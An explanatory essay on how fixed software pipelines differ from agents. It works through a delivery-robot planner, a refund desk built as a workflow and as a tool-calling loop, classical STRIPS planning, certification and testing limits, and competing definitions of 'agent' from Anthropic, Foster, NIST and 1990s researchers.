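# The line between fixed software pipelines and agents, and what learned planning does to it

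## Pipelines, plans and policies: the concepts needed

A software pipeline is a program whose components run in an order its authors fixed before deployment, each component passing its output to the next. An agent, in one common sense of the word, is a system that works out its own sequence of actions towards a goal while it is running. A system can be both. The software of a self-driving car or a warehouse robot may run the same few components in the same order many times a second, but one of those components, the planner, chooses what the machine does next.

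Engineers can write a planner by hand, as a set of rules or a search procedure, or they can train a model to plan. Suppose they replace the hand-written planner in a working program with a trained model and change nothing else. Whether the program still executes a fixed algorithm depends largely on what "fixed" means and which part of the program one calls the algorithm.

### A delivery robot

Take a small wheeled robot that carries parcels along footpaths. Its software runs this loop ten times a second:

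```
repeat until the robot reaches the customer's door:
    scene    = sense(cameras, satellite positioning)
    forecast = predict(scene)
    path     = plan(scene, forecast, goal)
    control(path)
```

The `sense` component builds a description of the surroundings and records any footpath the robot has found blocked. `predict` estimates where nearby pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, `plan` chooses a path, and `control` drives the wheels along it. Robotics courses teach a similar loop called sense-plan-act. In a 2025 University of Washington lecture, the steps are to estimate the robot's state, plan a sequence of motions, and control the robot so that it follows them.

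Control flow is the order in which a computer executes a program's steps, including the branches and loops. At the top level of the robot's software anyone can read the control flow straight off the page: `predict` always follows `sense`, and `control` always comes last. That makes the program a pipeline. Inside `plan` the flow may be a good deal more tangled, with branches that depend on the scene, but nothing that happens there can make `control` run before `predict`. The engineers settled that order at design time, before the robot went into use. At run time, while the robot is operating, only the data passing through the components change. (Engineers who build on language models use the same feature to separate workflows, in which code decides the next step, from agents, in which the model decides it.)

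### Plans, planners and policies

The robot's map has four places: the depot, a school, a bakery and the customer's door. The route through the school is 200 metres from the depot to the school and another 200 to the door. The route through the bakery is 250 metres to the bakery and another 300 to the door.

*Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024), a textbook on automated planning, starts from a set of states S, a set of actions A and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from performing action a in state s. If γ(s, a) is undefined, the robot cannot perform a in s. A plan is a finite sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. It solves the problem if performing the actions in order from the initial state leads to a goal state, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The robot at the depot has two sensible plans, ⟨go to school, go to door⟩ at 400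 metres and ⟨go to bakery, go to door⟩ at 550 metres. The first is optimal because its cost is lower.

A planner is anything, software or not, that takes a situation and a goal and produces a plan. In *1.4.2 Planners*, a section of the textbook *Planning Algorithms*, LaValle (2020) counts a person as a planner too, such as an engineer who designs a state machine that handles every situation. On that view, a robot with one route built into its code also had a planner, the engineer who chose the route at design time.

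Plans can fail, for example if a van parks across the path between the school and the door just after the robot leaves the depot. The simplest procedure that Ghallab and colleagues give for executing a plan observes the current state, takes the next action off the list, performs it if possible and otherwise stops and reports failure. A robot running that procedure stops at the school. The delivery robot instead calls `plan` again on every pass through its loop, so at the school it gets a new plan to go back to the depot, on to the bakery and then to the door, which adds another 750 metres. By the end it has covered 950 metres in four moves, a sequence that no engineer wrote down and no single plan contained.

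Ghallab and colleagues consider this kind of replanning normal when outside events are hard to foresee. They write that planning "does not lay an iron rail all the way to the goal". In a common arrangement called the receding horizon, the machine plans some distance ahead, performs one or more of the actions, checks the resulting state and decides whether to plan again.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, or at least for every situation its designers meant it to cover. For the small map, an engineer could write the policy as a table. The robot can be in four places, and each of the four stretches of footpath is either clear or blocked, which makes 4 × 2⁴ = 64 states and so 64 rows. The row for "at the school, last stretch blocked" would contain "go to the depot". The state needs careful definition, though, because the robot cannot see the van from the depot. If the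 state included only what is in view, the depot's row would send the robot back to the school, and it would go back and forth between the two places indefinitely. Ghallab and colleagues warn that a policy can trap a machine in a loop, and they explain how a modeller can add variables to the state to record the past. If the state records the blocked path, the depot's row sends the robot to the bakery.

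Fields use the word "plan" differently. In *A plan*, LaValle (2020) allows a plan to be either a simple sequence or a set of actions that depend on the state, which includes policies. The narrower usage is more convenient for the delivery robot. In that usage, a plan, which may have branches, leads from one particular situation to a goal, while a policy specifies an action for any situation the robot may be in.

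An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a machine is following a stored policy or planning as it acts. Ghallab and colleagues describe one procedure that looks up the action for the current state in a policy, and another that runs a limited search from that state and performs the action it finds. The two procedures are otherwise nearly identical. A robot that replans at every step therefore behaves as if it had a policy, even though nobody has written out an action for each state.

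A learned planner's choices depend wholly or partly on parameters, which are numbers set during training. In the delivery robot, a neural network might take the scene, the forecast and the goal and return a path directly. Or engineers might keep a hand-written search and train only the part that estimates which routes are worth exploring first. Ghallab and colleagues similarly distinguish learning a function that reacts to each situation without further reasoning from learning a model of the world to reason with. They say the reactive function is fast and effective but usually a "black box", while people can analyse the model.

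Robots can also combine the approaches. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues, 2026) credits different developers for a planning module, a safety filter and a navigation policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions receive. This research also includes work on footpath robots, such as *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), for which Coco Robotics donated data and equipment.

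A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters do not change after deployment. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, separates "learned (static)" from "learning (dynamic)" AI in its roadmap for AI safety, and a frozen model is static. The trained replacement for the delivery robot's `plan` component is a frozen model because its makers finish training the network before installing it and do not change its parameters afterwards.

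### What "fixed" can mean

People who call a program fixed may mean that its code doesn't change. A robot with fixed code, for example, has the same instructions in memory on its last day of service as on its first. For a trained component, it makes sense to count the parameters as part of the code, because changing them alters the behaviour just as editing a line would.

They may instead mean that the mapping from inputs to outputs is fixed. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, calls such an algorithm "locked". Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. The agency's examples range from static look-up tables and decision trees to complex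 classifiers, so an algorithm can be locked whatever the size of its mapping and however its makers arrived at it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a "deterministic algorithm" in almost the same words but omits the condition about change with use.

Fixed code does not guarantee a fixed mapping. A planner may pick at random between two routes of equal length. It may also search until its time runs out and return the best path found so far, so the answer depends on how busy the processor was. Memory has a similar effect. The depot looks the same on both of the robot's visits, but on the second the robot remembers the van and turns towards the bakery. Counting the memory, the random numbers and the processor's timing as inputs can restore the fixed mapping. That amounts to redrawing the boundary between the machine and its environment, which LaValle (2020), in *1.4.1 Algorithms*, calls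 an arbitrary line that varies from problem to problem. A fixed mapping does not require fixed code either, since programmers can rewrite a search to run faster without changing any of its answers.

A stricter meaning is that the machine makes the same moves in the same order on every run. A robot arm on a production line can work like this because its surroundings hardly vary.

The delivery robot can have fixed code and a fixed mapping without a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose its planner uses no random numbers and always finishes its search. On Monday the footpaths are clear, and the robot goes to the school and then to the door. On Tuesday the van is there, and the robot goes to the school, the depot, the bakery and the door. The software was not changed between the trips. If an engineer reset the robot's memory on Tuesday evening and played Monday's sensor recordings through the software,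 it would produce Monday's commands again. The two trips differed because the sensors picked up different conditions on the street.

Four versions of the `plan` component compare as follows, again assuming no random choices and no time limits:

| What `plan` contains | Fixed code and parameters | Fixed mapping | Fixed action sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored route | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless something blocks it |
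| A hand-written search | Yes | Yes | No |
| A frozen network | Yes | Yes | No |
| A network that goes on learning in use | No | No | No |

The hand-written search and the frozen network have the same entry in every column. They differ in how their mappings came about and in how a person could find out what each mapping contains before the robot goes out.

The word "algorithm" is also ambiguous. In the classical account, an algorithm is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads its input from a tape. LaValle points out that this requires someone to model the world and write it on the tape before the computation starts, and leaves it unclear what should happen if the world changes partway through. The van is such a change. LaValle therefore uses the term more loosely, counting both planners and plans as algorithms. On Tuesday the robot ran the same loop and planner as on Monday but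 carried out a different plan, so whether it executed "the same algorithm" depends on whether the speaker means the loop, the planner or the plan.

### Certification, and why it helps to list behaviour

In certification, an authority accepts, on evidence, that a system meets a requirement. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) describes it as a judgment based on claims about what could go wrong and how much risk is tolerable, evidence such as tests, analyses and reviews, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. For example, a city might require that the delivery robot never plan a path within half a metre of a pedestrian's predicted position. The manufacturer would submit its evidence, and the city's inspector would accept or reject it. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence, and general safety standards use safety integrity levels to grade how strong it must be. The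 authority normally judges a whole product. As Rushby notes, the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but has no procedure for certifying software separately from the aircraft that carries it.

Reliability requirements can be far stricter than testing can verify. A standard target for airborne systems is a catastrophic failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby gives one derivation, in which a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system has ten ways to fail catastrophically, then each of those hundred failure modes must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour if no catastrophic failure is to be expected in the fleet's lifetime. Rushby puts the limit of accurate measurement for software failure rates at about 10⁻³. The remaining confidence has to come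 from reasoning about what the system would do in untested situations.

Such reasoning is easier if someone can list the system's behaviour beforehand. According to Rushby, certification at design time assumes the system is fixed and its makers can anticipate every circumstance it will meet. In a report on adaptive systems in aviation, Rockwell Collins and SIFT likewise trace current civil certification to the idea that developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

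An inspector could read all 64 rows of the delivery robot's route table in an afternoon, but could not check every arrangement of pedestrians around the robot. Ten nearby pedestrians, each in any one of 10,000 small squares of ground, have 10⁴⁰ possible arrangements, and a computer checking a billion every second would need about 10³¹ seconds. Inspectors instead group similar situations and reason about each group. Suppose the hand-written planner contains a line that discards every path passing within half a metre of a predicted position, and no later step can alter the path. An inspector can then show from the code, with one short argument, that the planner never chooses such a path in any of the 10⁴⁰ arrangements. That argument applies only to the planner, so a bad forecast from `predict` could still send the robot into someone's way, which is one reason to judge the whole machine.

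A network trained to produce the paths may keep the same distance in every test, but an inspector cannot point to a line in its parameters that sets that distance. Ghallab and colleagues call learned reactive functions difficult to explain, verify or validate, and recommend additional mechanisms for doing so. The manufacturer could not argue from the code and would have to offer the inspector something else, such as tests on a large sample of scenes or a separate check on each path before the vehicle follows it.

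## How software engineers separate workflows from agents

Engineers who build on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text, distinguish workflows from agents by what determines the running program's next step. The program is a workflow if code that a developer wrote beforehand determines the step, and an agent if the model's output does. When these engineers say that the model "decides", they mean that it returns text specifying an action, which the surrounding program carries out.

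### The criterion and its source

The usual wording of the distinction comes from *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for the AI company Anthropic in December 2024. Some of Anthropic's customers used "agent" for systems that work independently over long periods, and others used it for systems that follow a prescribed procedure. Schluntz and Zhang call all of these agentic systems and divide them into workflows, in which models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A tool is any function that the program can run at the model's request, such as a database query or a payment.

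The simplest workflow in the guide is a chain, in which each call to the model works on the output of the previous call. One call might write marketing copy and the next translate it. In routing, a model or an ordinary classifier sorts the input, and code sends each kind to its own follow-up procedure. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results. They recommend agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, and warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

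Spring's *Building Effective Agents*, part of the documentation for a Java programming framework, repeats Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents almost word for word. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Anthropic's definition of an agent in comparing 24 systems.

Microsoft phrases the criterion as a question in its Agent Framework documentation: "who should decide what happens next?" Developers answer it separately for each decision, such as which subtask to tackle next or when to ask a person. To fix in advance when a person must approve something, a developer puts an approval gate at a set point in the workflow. Otherwise, the developer attaches the approval to a particular tool, and the program asks for approval only if the model calls that tool. The answers place a program on a spectrum from a single model with tools that picks every step to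 a traditional pipeline that runs without any model. Microsoft expects most real applications to fall in between, with code fixing the order of the main steps and agents working inside some of them.

### A refund desk built both ways

Suppose an online shop wants to automate its refund requests. Its developers could write this workflow:

```
order = look_up_order(message)
label = model("Answer approve, decline or refer", message, order, policy)
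if label is "approve":
    issue_refund(order)
    email_customer("refunded")
else if label is "decline":
    email_customer("declined")
else:
    open_staff_ticket(order)
    email_customer("referred to staff")
```

The model reads the request and returns one word. The code does everything else, including sending the case to staff if the model returns an unexpected word.

The developers could instead give the model five tools, which look up an order, search the refund policy, issue a refund, email the customer and open a staff ticket. The program around the model is then a tool-calling loop:

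```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + message
repeat up to 10 times:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply requests no tool:
        close the case and stop
    result = run(requested tool, requested arguments)
    history = history + reply + result
alert a member of staff
```

On each pass, the program sends the model the full history, including a description of each tool and its arguments. The model returns either an ordinary answer or a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the order number to look up. Because the model cannot run the tool itself, the program runs the corresponding function and adds the result to the history. It then calls the model again with the longer history, so the next request can depend on what the last tool returned. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool request, or when the program reaches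 its limit of ten calls. Yu and colleagues describe the same cycle in LangChain, a popular framework for such programs. Anthropic notes that developers commonly cap the number of passes.

*Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) describes the loop as two assignments, aₜ ← M(sₜ, m) and sₜ₊₁ ← exec(aₜ). The model M picks an action aₜ given the current state sₜ and the memory m, and executing the action produces the next state. The second assignment resembles the planning textbook's function γ(s, a), which gives the state that results from taking action a in state s. But a planner can evaluate γ without executing the action, whereas the refund program determines what a tool does in a given case by running it.

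The loop's control flow is short and fixed. A tool runs only after a call to the model, and the loop makes at most ten tool calls. The delivery robot's program was similarly fixed, always running `plan` between `predict` and `control`. But nothing in the loop's code sets the sequence in which the refund desk looks up orders, pays out money and writes to customers.

### Three paths and twelve million sequences

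The workflow has three paths, one for each label, so a tester can run all of its code with three cases. The tester also has to measure how often the model picks the right label, perhaps by running it on a few hundred past requests that staff have already judged. A wrong label could cause the program to refund a customer who should have been refused, but not to refund the same request twice, because no path contains two refunds.

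The loop may call any of five tools at each step. There are 5 possible sequences of one call, 25 of two calls and so on up to 9,765,625 of ten calls. The total number of non-empty sequences is

5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = (5¹¹ − 5)/4 = 12,207,030.

At one test per second, trying each sequence once would take 141 days, and those tests would not account for the calls' arguments or results. If every call could either succeed or fail, each step would have ten possibilities instead of five. The total would then be 11,111,111,110, and the tests would take about 352 years.

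Most of these sequences make no sense, and a capable model would rarely produce them. About 7.4 million of them call the refund tool more than once, and the tester cannot rule those out by reading the loop, because nothing in it prevents them.

The tester can run the agent on a sample of typical requests and check whether each case ends correctly, whatever route the agent takes. Anthropic recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, which for the shop would be a copy of its systems where refunds move no money. If 300 randomly chosen requests all end correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, as long as future requests resemble the sample. The developers can also put a rule into the tool. If `issue_refund` rejects any order that already has a refund, no sequence of calls can refund the same order twice, and a tester can confirm this by reading that one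 function.

The agent's loop is hard to test because the model's parameters determine which step comes next, and that choice may depend on the whole history. The number of possible sequences does not by itself make testing hard. An ordinary program that sends each of one to ten items to one of five handlers has exactly as many paths, but programmers can test it with a handful of cases because they can read the condition that selects the handler and reason about one item at a time.

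### Hard cases

In the refund workflow, the model's label selects the branch, so in one sense the model chooses the next step. Anthropic still classes routing as a workflow because developers wrote every branch in advance. The same reasoning applies when a model chooses a path through a larger fixed graph. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, states that orchestration, however elaborate, remains scripted if all its branches and stopping conditions can be known before the program runs.

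That rule is less clear than it looks. The tool-calling loop also has a known set of branches, one per tool, and a known limit of ten calls. If the developers cut it to three tools and one call, the loop has three non-empty sequences, as many as the router has paths. Raising both numbers again brings back the twelve million sequences, and there is no obvious point at which the program becomes an agent. What the tools do also matters. A loop limited to one call, with a single tool that runs any program the model writes, has one possible sequence but an enormous range of behaviour.

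A retry loop is a workflow if code checks the model's output and calls the model again when the check fails, up to three times, because the code controls the repetition. Anthropic also counts the "evaluator-optimizer" pattern as a workflow. One model call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats. If the program stops when the critic approves the draft, a model determines how long the program runs, as in an agent, but code still determines what happens on each pass.

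Anthropic's "orchestrator-workers" pattern is harder to classify by the criterion. A central model breaks a task into subtasks, passes them to other model calls and combines the results. Schluntz and Zhang suggest it for programming jobs where the number of files to change depends on the task. They class it as a workflow, though they acknowledge that the central model determines the subtasks. Under Microsoft's question, a system counts as an agent if the model determines which subtask comes next.

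A model may also write a complete plan that the program then follows exactly. *Workflow vs. Agent* treats this as a workflow that the AI wrote for one task, and treats the system as agentic only if it can revise the plan partway through. The model chooses the steps in both cases, but the cases differ in when it chooses them and in whether a person or program can check the whole list before the first step runs.

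Anthropic's distinction applies to systems built on language models, so it doesn't cover a Kubernetes operator, which contains no model. Kubernetes is a system for running software across many computers, and an operator is a program that keeps part of such a system in a desired state. If five copies of a web server should be running and one crashes, the operator starts another. It works for months without anyone telling it what to do next. Whether it counts as an agent depends on other definitions, some of them much older.

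### What "agent" meant in the 1990s

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about a dozen definitions of an agent and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. They accept that a thermostat qualifies. A payroll program does not, because its output normally doesn't affect its later input and because it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again. The Kubernetes operator is an agent by this definition. Franklin and Graesser list "flexible", meaning that an agent's actions are not scripted, as an optional property, whereas Anthropic made something very close to it the defining feature of agents.

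In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) distinguished a weak and a strong notion of agency. In the weak notion, an agent operates without direct human intervention, has some control over its actions and internal state, communicates with other agents, responds to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The strong notion adds that people describe or build the system using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as belief and intention. Neither notion specifies whether the agent follows rules its programmers wrote or works out its own steps.

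Wooldridge and Jennings feared that without some discussion "agent" could become a "noise" term. Decades later, in a blog post recommending Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, Willison complained that most people who use the word seem to assume everyone else shares their definition.

### Executing a policy and generating one

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) argues at length that a Kubernetes operator is not an agent. Foster proposes that computer science treat the agent as a basic unit alongside the process, which is a running program as an operating system manages it. In Foster's words, "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster's agents persist over time, act without waiting for a request, pursue goals and work in open environments, where no one has a complete model of what the system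 may meet. Foster admits that none of these properties is new and that operators, automated trading systems and spacecraft have some or all of them.

Foster considers agents new in how their behaviour comes about. The operator executes a policy in which a developer specified, before deployment, which corrective actions follow from which observations. Trading systems likewise execute strategies that analysts defined, and an adaptive controller adjusts numbers within a fixed control law. An agent built on a large general-purpose model generates its policy only after someone states a goal in ordinary language. Its set of actions, permissions and computing budget still limit what it can do.

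Foster presents this as a continuum with four steps:

1. **Fixed procedure.** The delivery robot with one stored route is an example.
2. **Parameterized policy.** A thermostat follows the same rule at whatever temperature its owner sets.
3. **Planner or synthesizer.** The robot's hand-written search belongs here, as does software that writes a program to meet a formal specification.
4. **Open-ended policy generator.** A model with general tools and a goal in plain English comes closest to this end.

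The four steps are Foster's, and the examples are illustrations. Each step leaves more of the behaviour to be settled at run time rather than at design time.

Planners have also long produced new courses of action at run time, and Remote Agent did so aboard a spacecraft a quarter of a century ago. Foster locates the difference between planners and current agents at the "action–model boundary". Before a classical planner can run, engineers have to give it a formal description of the possible states, the actions, the effect of each action and the goal. For the delivery robot, these are the sets S and A, the function γ and the customer's door. The hard part for the planner is searching within that description. A current agent has a description that is incomplete or only implicit in the model's parameters, so while it acts, it also has to work out which observations matter, what a tool will do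 and whether it can undo an action. For example, the refund agent might find that a payment has bounced because the customer closed the account. If the tool's description does not mention closed accounts, the agent has to infer from an error message that the shop still has the money and that another attempt will also fail.

This difference is real, but less stable than the word "boundary" suggests. Anthropic advises developers to document each tool with examples, edge cases and a clear account of how it differs from other tools. Such documentation is an action model in prose. Foster goes further and recommends that services publish contracts stating what must be true before an action, what will be true afterwards and whether the action is reversible. An agent with complete contracts would be in much the same position as a classical planner. Better documentation could therefore move an agent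 back along the continuum, even if its model and loop stayed the same.

Foster also concedes that a foundation model is a fixed function while it is in use. If any random numbers are counted as inputs, a frozen model's mapping from histories to next actions exists before the agent receives its first goal. That mapping is a policy, like the delivery robot's route table. Foster's claim that a generated policy does not exist in advance is therefore true of the course of action for a particular goal, but not of the mapping as a whole. Foster's distinction still holds because it depends on what the designers supplied, and they wrote no list of behaviours and no model of how actions change the world.

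Testers therefore have to examine the generator as well as any one policy. Foster defines an agent with policy generator Π as safe if every state reachable under any policy that Π may generate lies in S_safe, the set of acceptable states. For the refund desk, S_safe might contain every state in which no order has been refunded twice. Checking every policy that Π could generate may be infeasible, so Foster recommends enforcing important rules in a small trusted component outside the generator. The duplicate check inside `issue_refund` is a very small component of this kind.

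Foster's working definition of an agent has four parts (G, Π, M, E), where G is the goal, M is memory that persists across interactions and E is the set of available actions and observations. Foster calls this a conceptual breakdown and leaves the formal model to later research. The definition excludes the Kubernetes operator, a robot on a predefined trajectory and a language model that keeps no memory between requests.

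### One system, several verdicts

In *Agentic Software Engineering*, Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) use the word "agent" for both what Anthropic calls workflows and what it calls agents. They place systems on a spectrum between agency, carrying out a given plan, and autonomy, formulating the plan. They call a workflow whose logic developers wrote a "workflow agent" with high agency, and a system that plans how to reach a goal an "autonomous agent". They consider the difference important for maintenance, since developers have to rewrite a workflow's code to change its behaviour but can redirect an autonomous agent in plain language. Earlier in the paper, however, they define autonomy as the capacity to formulate goals. By that definition the refund loop has agency but no autonomy, because the shop set its goal.

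The US standards institute NIST approaches the subject from the perspective of security. Its fullest definition is in the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), which defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model and software that equips the model with tools for a range of "discretionary actions". The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots and document-search assistants that do not act autonomously. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a programme to promote common standards and protocols, describes agents only as AI "capable of autonomous actions".

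Anthropic (2026) replied in March that there was no settled definition of agents, and in its own answer used the term for systems that can determine what actions to take and then take them. By October NIST was using a looser definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines agents as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously execute actions towards a specified goal. Under this definition agents "typically" contain a generative model, so systems without one are no longer excluded.

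Applied to the same four systems, the definitions give different results:

| System | Franklin and Graesser | Anthropic | Foster | NIST, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes operator | Agent | Not covered | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Delivery robot with a hand-written search | Agent | Not covered | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Refund workflow with a router | Not an agent | Workflow | Not an agent | Unclear |
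| Refund loop that starts each case afresh | Agent | Agent | Unclear | Agent |

Foster explicitly classifies the operator, and Anthropic explicitly classifies routing. The other entries come from applying the definitions. The refund workflow is unclear under NIST's wording because the model only returns a label, and people could disagree about whether that is a discretionary action. The refund loop is unclear under Foster's definition because it chooses its own steps but keeps no memory between customers.

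Replacing the delivery robot's search with a frozen network would not change how Franklin and Graesser classify the robot, since it would still sense, act and pursue its goal. NIST's January classification would depend on whether a network that outputs paths counts as a generative model. Foster's classification is harder to predict. Unlike the classical planner, the network might meet Foster's requirement of working without an explicit model of actions. But Foster also requires a general-purpose generator, and this network would only plan routes along footpaths.

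## How hand-written planners compose actions, and why they still counted as programs

Long before anyone trained a model to do it, planning programs produced sequences of actions that nobody had written down. Programmers described each available action and wrote a procedure for combining actions, which the computer used to work out a sequence when it received a goal. One such planner helped run a spacecraft in 1999. Another chooses an airport when the pilot of a light aircraft collapses, and aircraft that carry it received certification in 2020.

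### Actions with preconditions and effects

The classic way to describe actions comes from STRIPS, a problem-solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note, set out the design, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented it at a conference the next year under the same title. A state in STRIPS is a set of statements that hold at one moment, such as "the robot is at the depot". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and two lists of effects. The delete list contains statements that stop being true, and the add list contains statements that become true. For the delivery robot, an engineer might write:

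| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| go(x, y) | robot at x, path from x to y clear | robot at x | robot at y |
| load(p, x) | robot at x, parcel p at x | p at x | p on board |
| unload(p, x) | robot at x, p on board | p on board | p at x |

If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the next state is

γ(s, a) = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a).

If the preconditions of action a don't hold in state s, the resulting state γ(s, a) is undefined. When a is applied, any statement on neither its add list nor its delete list stays as it was. An earlier system needed a separate axiom to say that boxes stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove this again after every move. Nilsson and Fikes adopted their convention largely to avoid that work.

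The simplest way to find a plan is to apply every possible action to the initial state, then every possible action to each resulting state, and so on until a state satisfies the goal. Nilsson and Fikes expected this to generate far too many states for a robot with many actions, so they borrowed a strategy from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver. With this strategy, the planner looks for an action that would reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. If that action's preconditions don't hold yet, meeting them becomes a new goal.

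Suppose the goal is "parcel at door". Only unload(parcel, door) adds that statement, and it requires the parcel to be on board and the robot to be at the door. The robot and the parcel are both at the depot, so load(parcel, depot) meets the first requirement. The action go(school, door) meets the second, but it requires the robot to be at the school, and go(depot, school) puts it there. The finished plan is to load the parcel, go to the school, go to the door and unload.

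Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator, a description that the planner manipulates, from the routine that moves the robot. The set of operators is the formal action model that, in Foster's account, separates classical planners from current agents. If an operator leaves out something that its routine does, the planner can produce a plan that works in the model but fails when the robot carries it out.

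### A search on sixteen cells

In a small enough problem, trying everything is practical. Suppose the robot has to cross a yard of sixteen cells from S to G, and crates block the cells marked #:

```
S . # .
. . # .
# . . .
. . # G
```

Breadth-first search examines the start, then every cell one move away, then every cell two moves away, and so on:

```
plan(start, goal, blocked):
    queue = [start]
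    reached = {start}
    while queue is not empty:
        cell = take the first cell from queue
        if cell is goal:
            return the moves that led from start to cell
        for move in (right, down, left, up):
            next = the cell that move leads to
            if next is in the yard, not blocked and not in reached:
                record that move led from cell to next
                add next to reached and to the end of queue
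    return "no plan"
```

Numbering the cells by their distance from the start gives this picture at the moment the search stops:

```
0 1 # .
1 2 # 6
# 3 4 5
5 4 # 6
```

The plan is to move right, down, down, right, right, down. An equally short plan starts with down, but the code tries right first. The search never reaches the top right corner, which is seven moves away.

Two tests can exercise every branch of this code. The first uses the yard above, where the search runs into the edge, a crate and a cell it has already reached, and then finds the goal. The second uses a yard with crates on both cells beside the start, so the queue empties and the code returns "no plan". A tester could therefore report complete branch coverage, a structural coverage measure that safety standards use, after seeing the program produce only one plan.

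The same code has to handle many other yards. The robot can start in any of 16 cells, its goal can be any of the other 15, and each of the remaining 14 cells is either clear or blocked. That makes

16 × 15 × 2¹⁴ = 3,932,160

different problems, of which the two tests cover about one in two million. Some of the problems have no solution. If the robot starts in a corner with both neighbouring cells blocked, it cannot reach any of the 13 cells beyond them, and that situation alone accounts for 4 × 13 × 2¹² = 212,992 problems.

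At 100,000 searches a second, a computer could run all 3,932,160 problems in about 40 seconds. A five-by-five yard has about 5 billion problems, which would take 14 hours. A six-by-six yard has about 21.6 trillion, which would take almost seven years. The larger yards use the same code with a different yard size.

### What soundness guarantees

A planner is sound if every plan it returns solves the problem it received. An engineer can prove that the yard planner is sound by reading its code. The search adds a cell to `reached` only if a legal move leads there from a cell it has already reached, so a chain of legal moves leads from the start to every reached cell. The code returns a plan only when the chain ends at the goal. This proof covers all 3,932,160 problems and yards of any other size.

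The planner is also complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists, because it gives up only after examining every cell the robot could reach. It examines nearer cells first, so its plans are as short as possible.

All of these guarantees are relative to the model. If someone moves a crate after the robot has made its map, a sound plan can lead into the crate. If a cell contains wet concrete and the model doesn't represent concrete, a plan that crosses the cell is still sound. Soundness also doesn't guarantee that the goal was the right one or limit how long the search will take. A sound planner may never return a plan, since the definition concerns only the plans it does return. The proof covers the procedure as written, so it doesn't rule out faults in the compiler or in the code that carries out the plan.

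### One policy in three forms

A robot that reruns the search before every move is in effect following a policy. An engineer could get the same policy without searching at run time by solving all 3,932,160 problems beforehand and storing the first move of each solution, or "no plan", in a table. At three bits per entry, the table would take about 1.5 megabytes.

The engineer could also train a neural network to imitate the table. Its input might be 48 numbers, sixteen each for the robot's position, the goal and the blocked cells. Its output might be five scores, one for each move and one for "no plan". If the option with the highest score matched the table in every case, the search, the table and the network would be the same policy. If the network matched 99.9% of the entries, it would be wrong in about 3,932 cases, and some of those errors might send the robot into a crate or back and forth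 between two cells. For a yard this small, the engineer could find every error by comparing the network with the table.

Researchers argued in the late 1980s about whether robots should store their plans this way. Schoppers (1987) proposed in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* that a planner build one "universal plan" in advance that compactly represents every classical plan. The robot's surroundings would then determine which part it executed. Schoppers's example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocked them over.

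Two years later Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that such plans would usually be too large to store. The argument counts possibilities. A robot with n on-off sensors can be in 2ⁿ situations. If it has a actuators, each of which can be on or off, there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans. Suppose an engineer wants to build the plan as a circuit of g logic gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 types of gate, and each of the 2g + a connections can come from any of g + n places, so there are at most

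16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits. For every universal plan to have a circuit, this number has to be at least as large as the number of plans, which forces g to grow exponentially with n. With one actuator and 20 sensors, g comes to about 31,000 gates. With 40 sensors it is about 15 billion. Ginsberg concluded that a robot has to do some of its reasoning at run time.

The counting argument is correct for arbitrary plans, but useful plans may be far from arbitrary. The table for the yard policy, for example, grows explosively with the size of the yard, yet a dozen lines of code compute any entry quickly. According to *Towards Efficient Universal* (2000), a later technical study, Schoppers's defence rested largely on this kind of structure in planning problems. David Chapman's reply to Ginsberg, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, describes Blockhead, a reactive system that efficiently solves a problem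 Ginsberg had offered as infeasible, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake".

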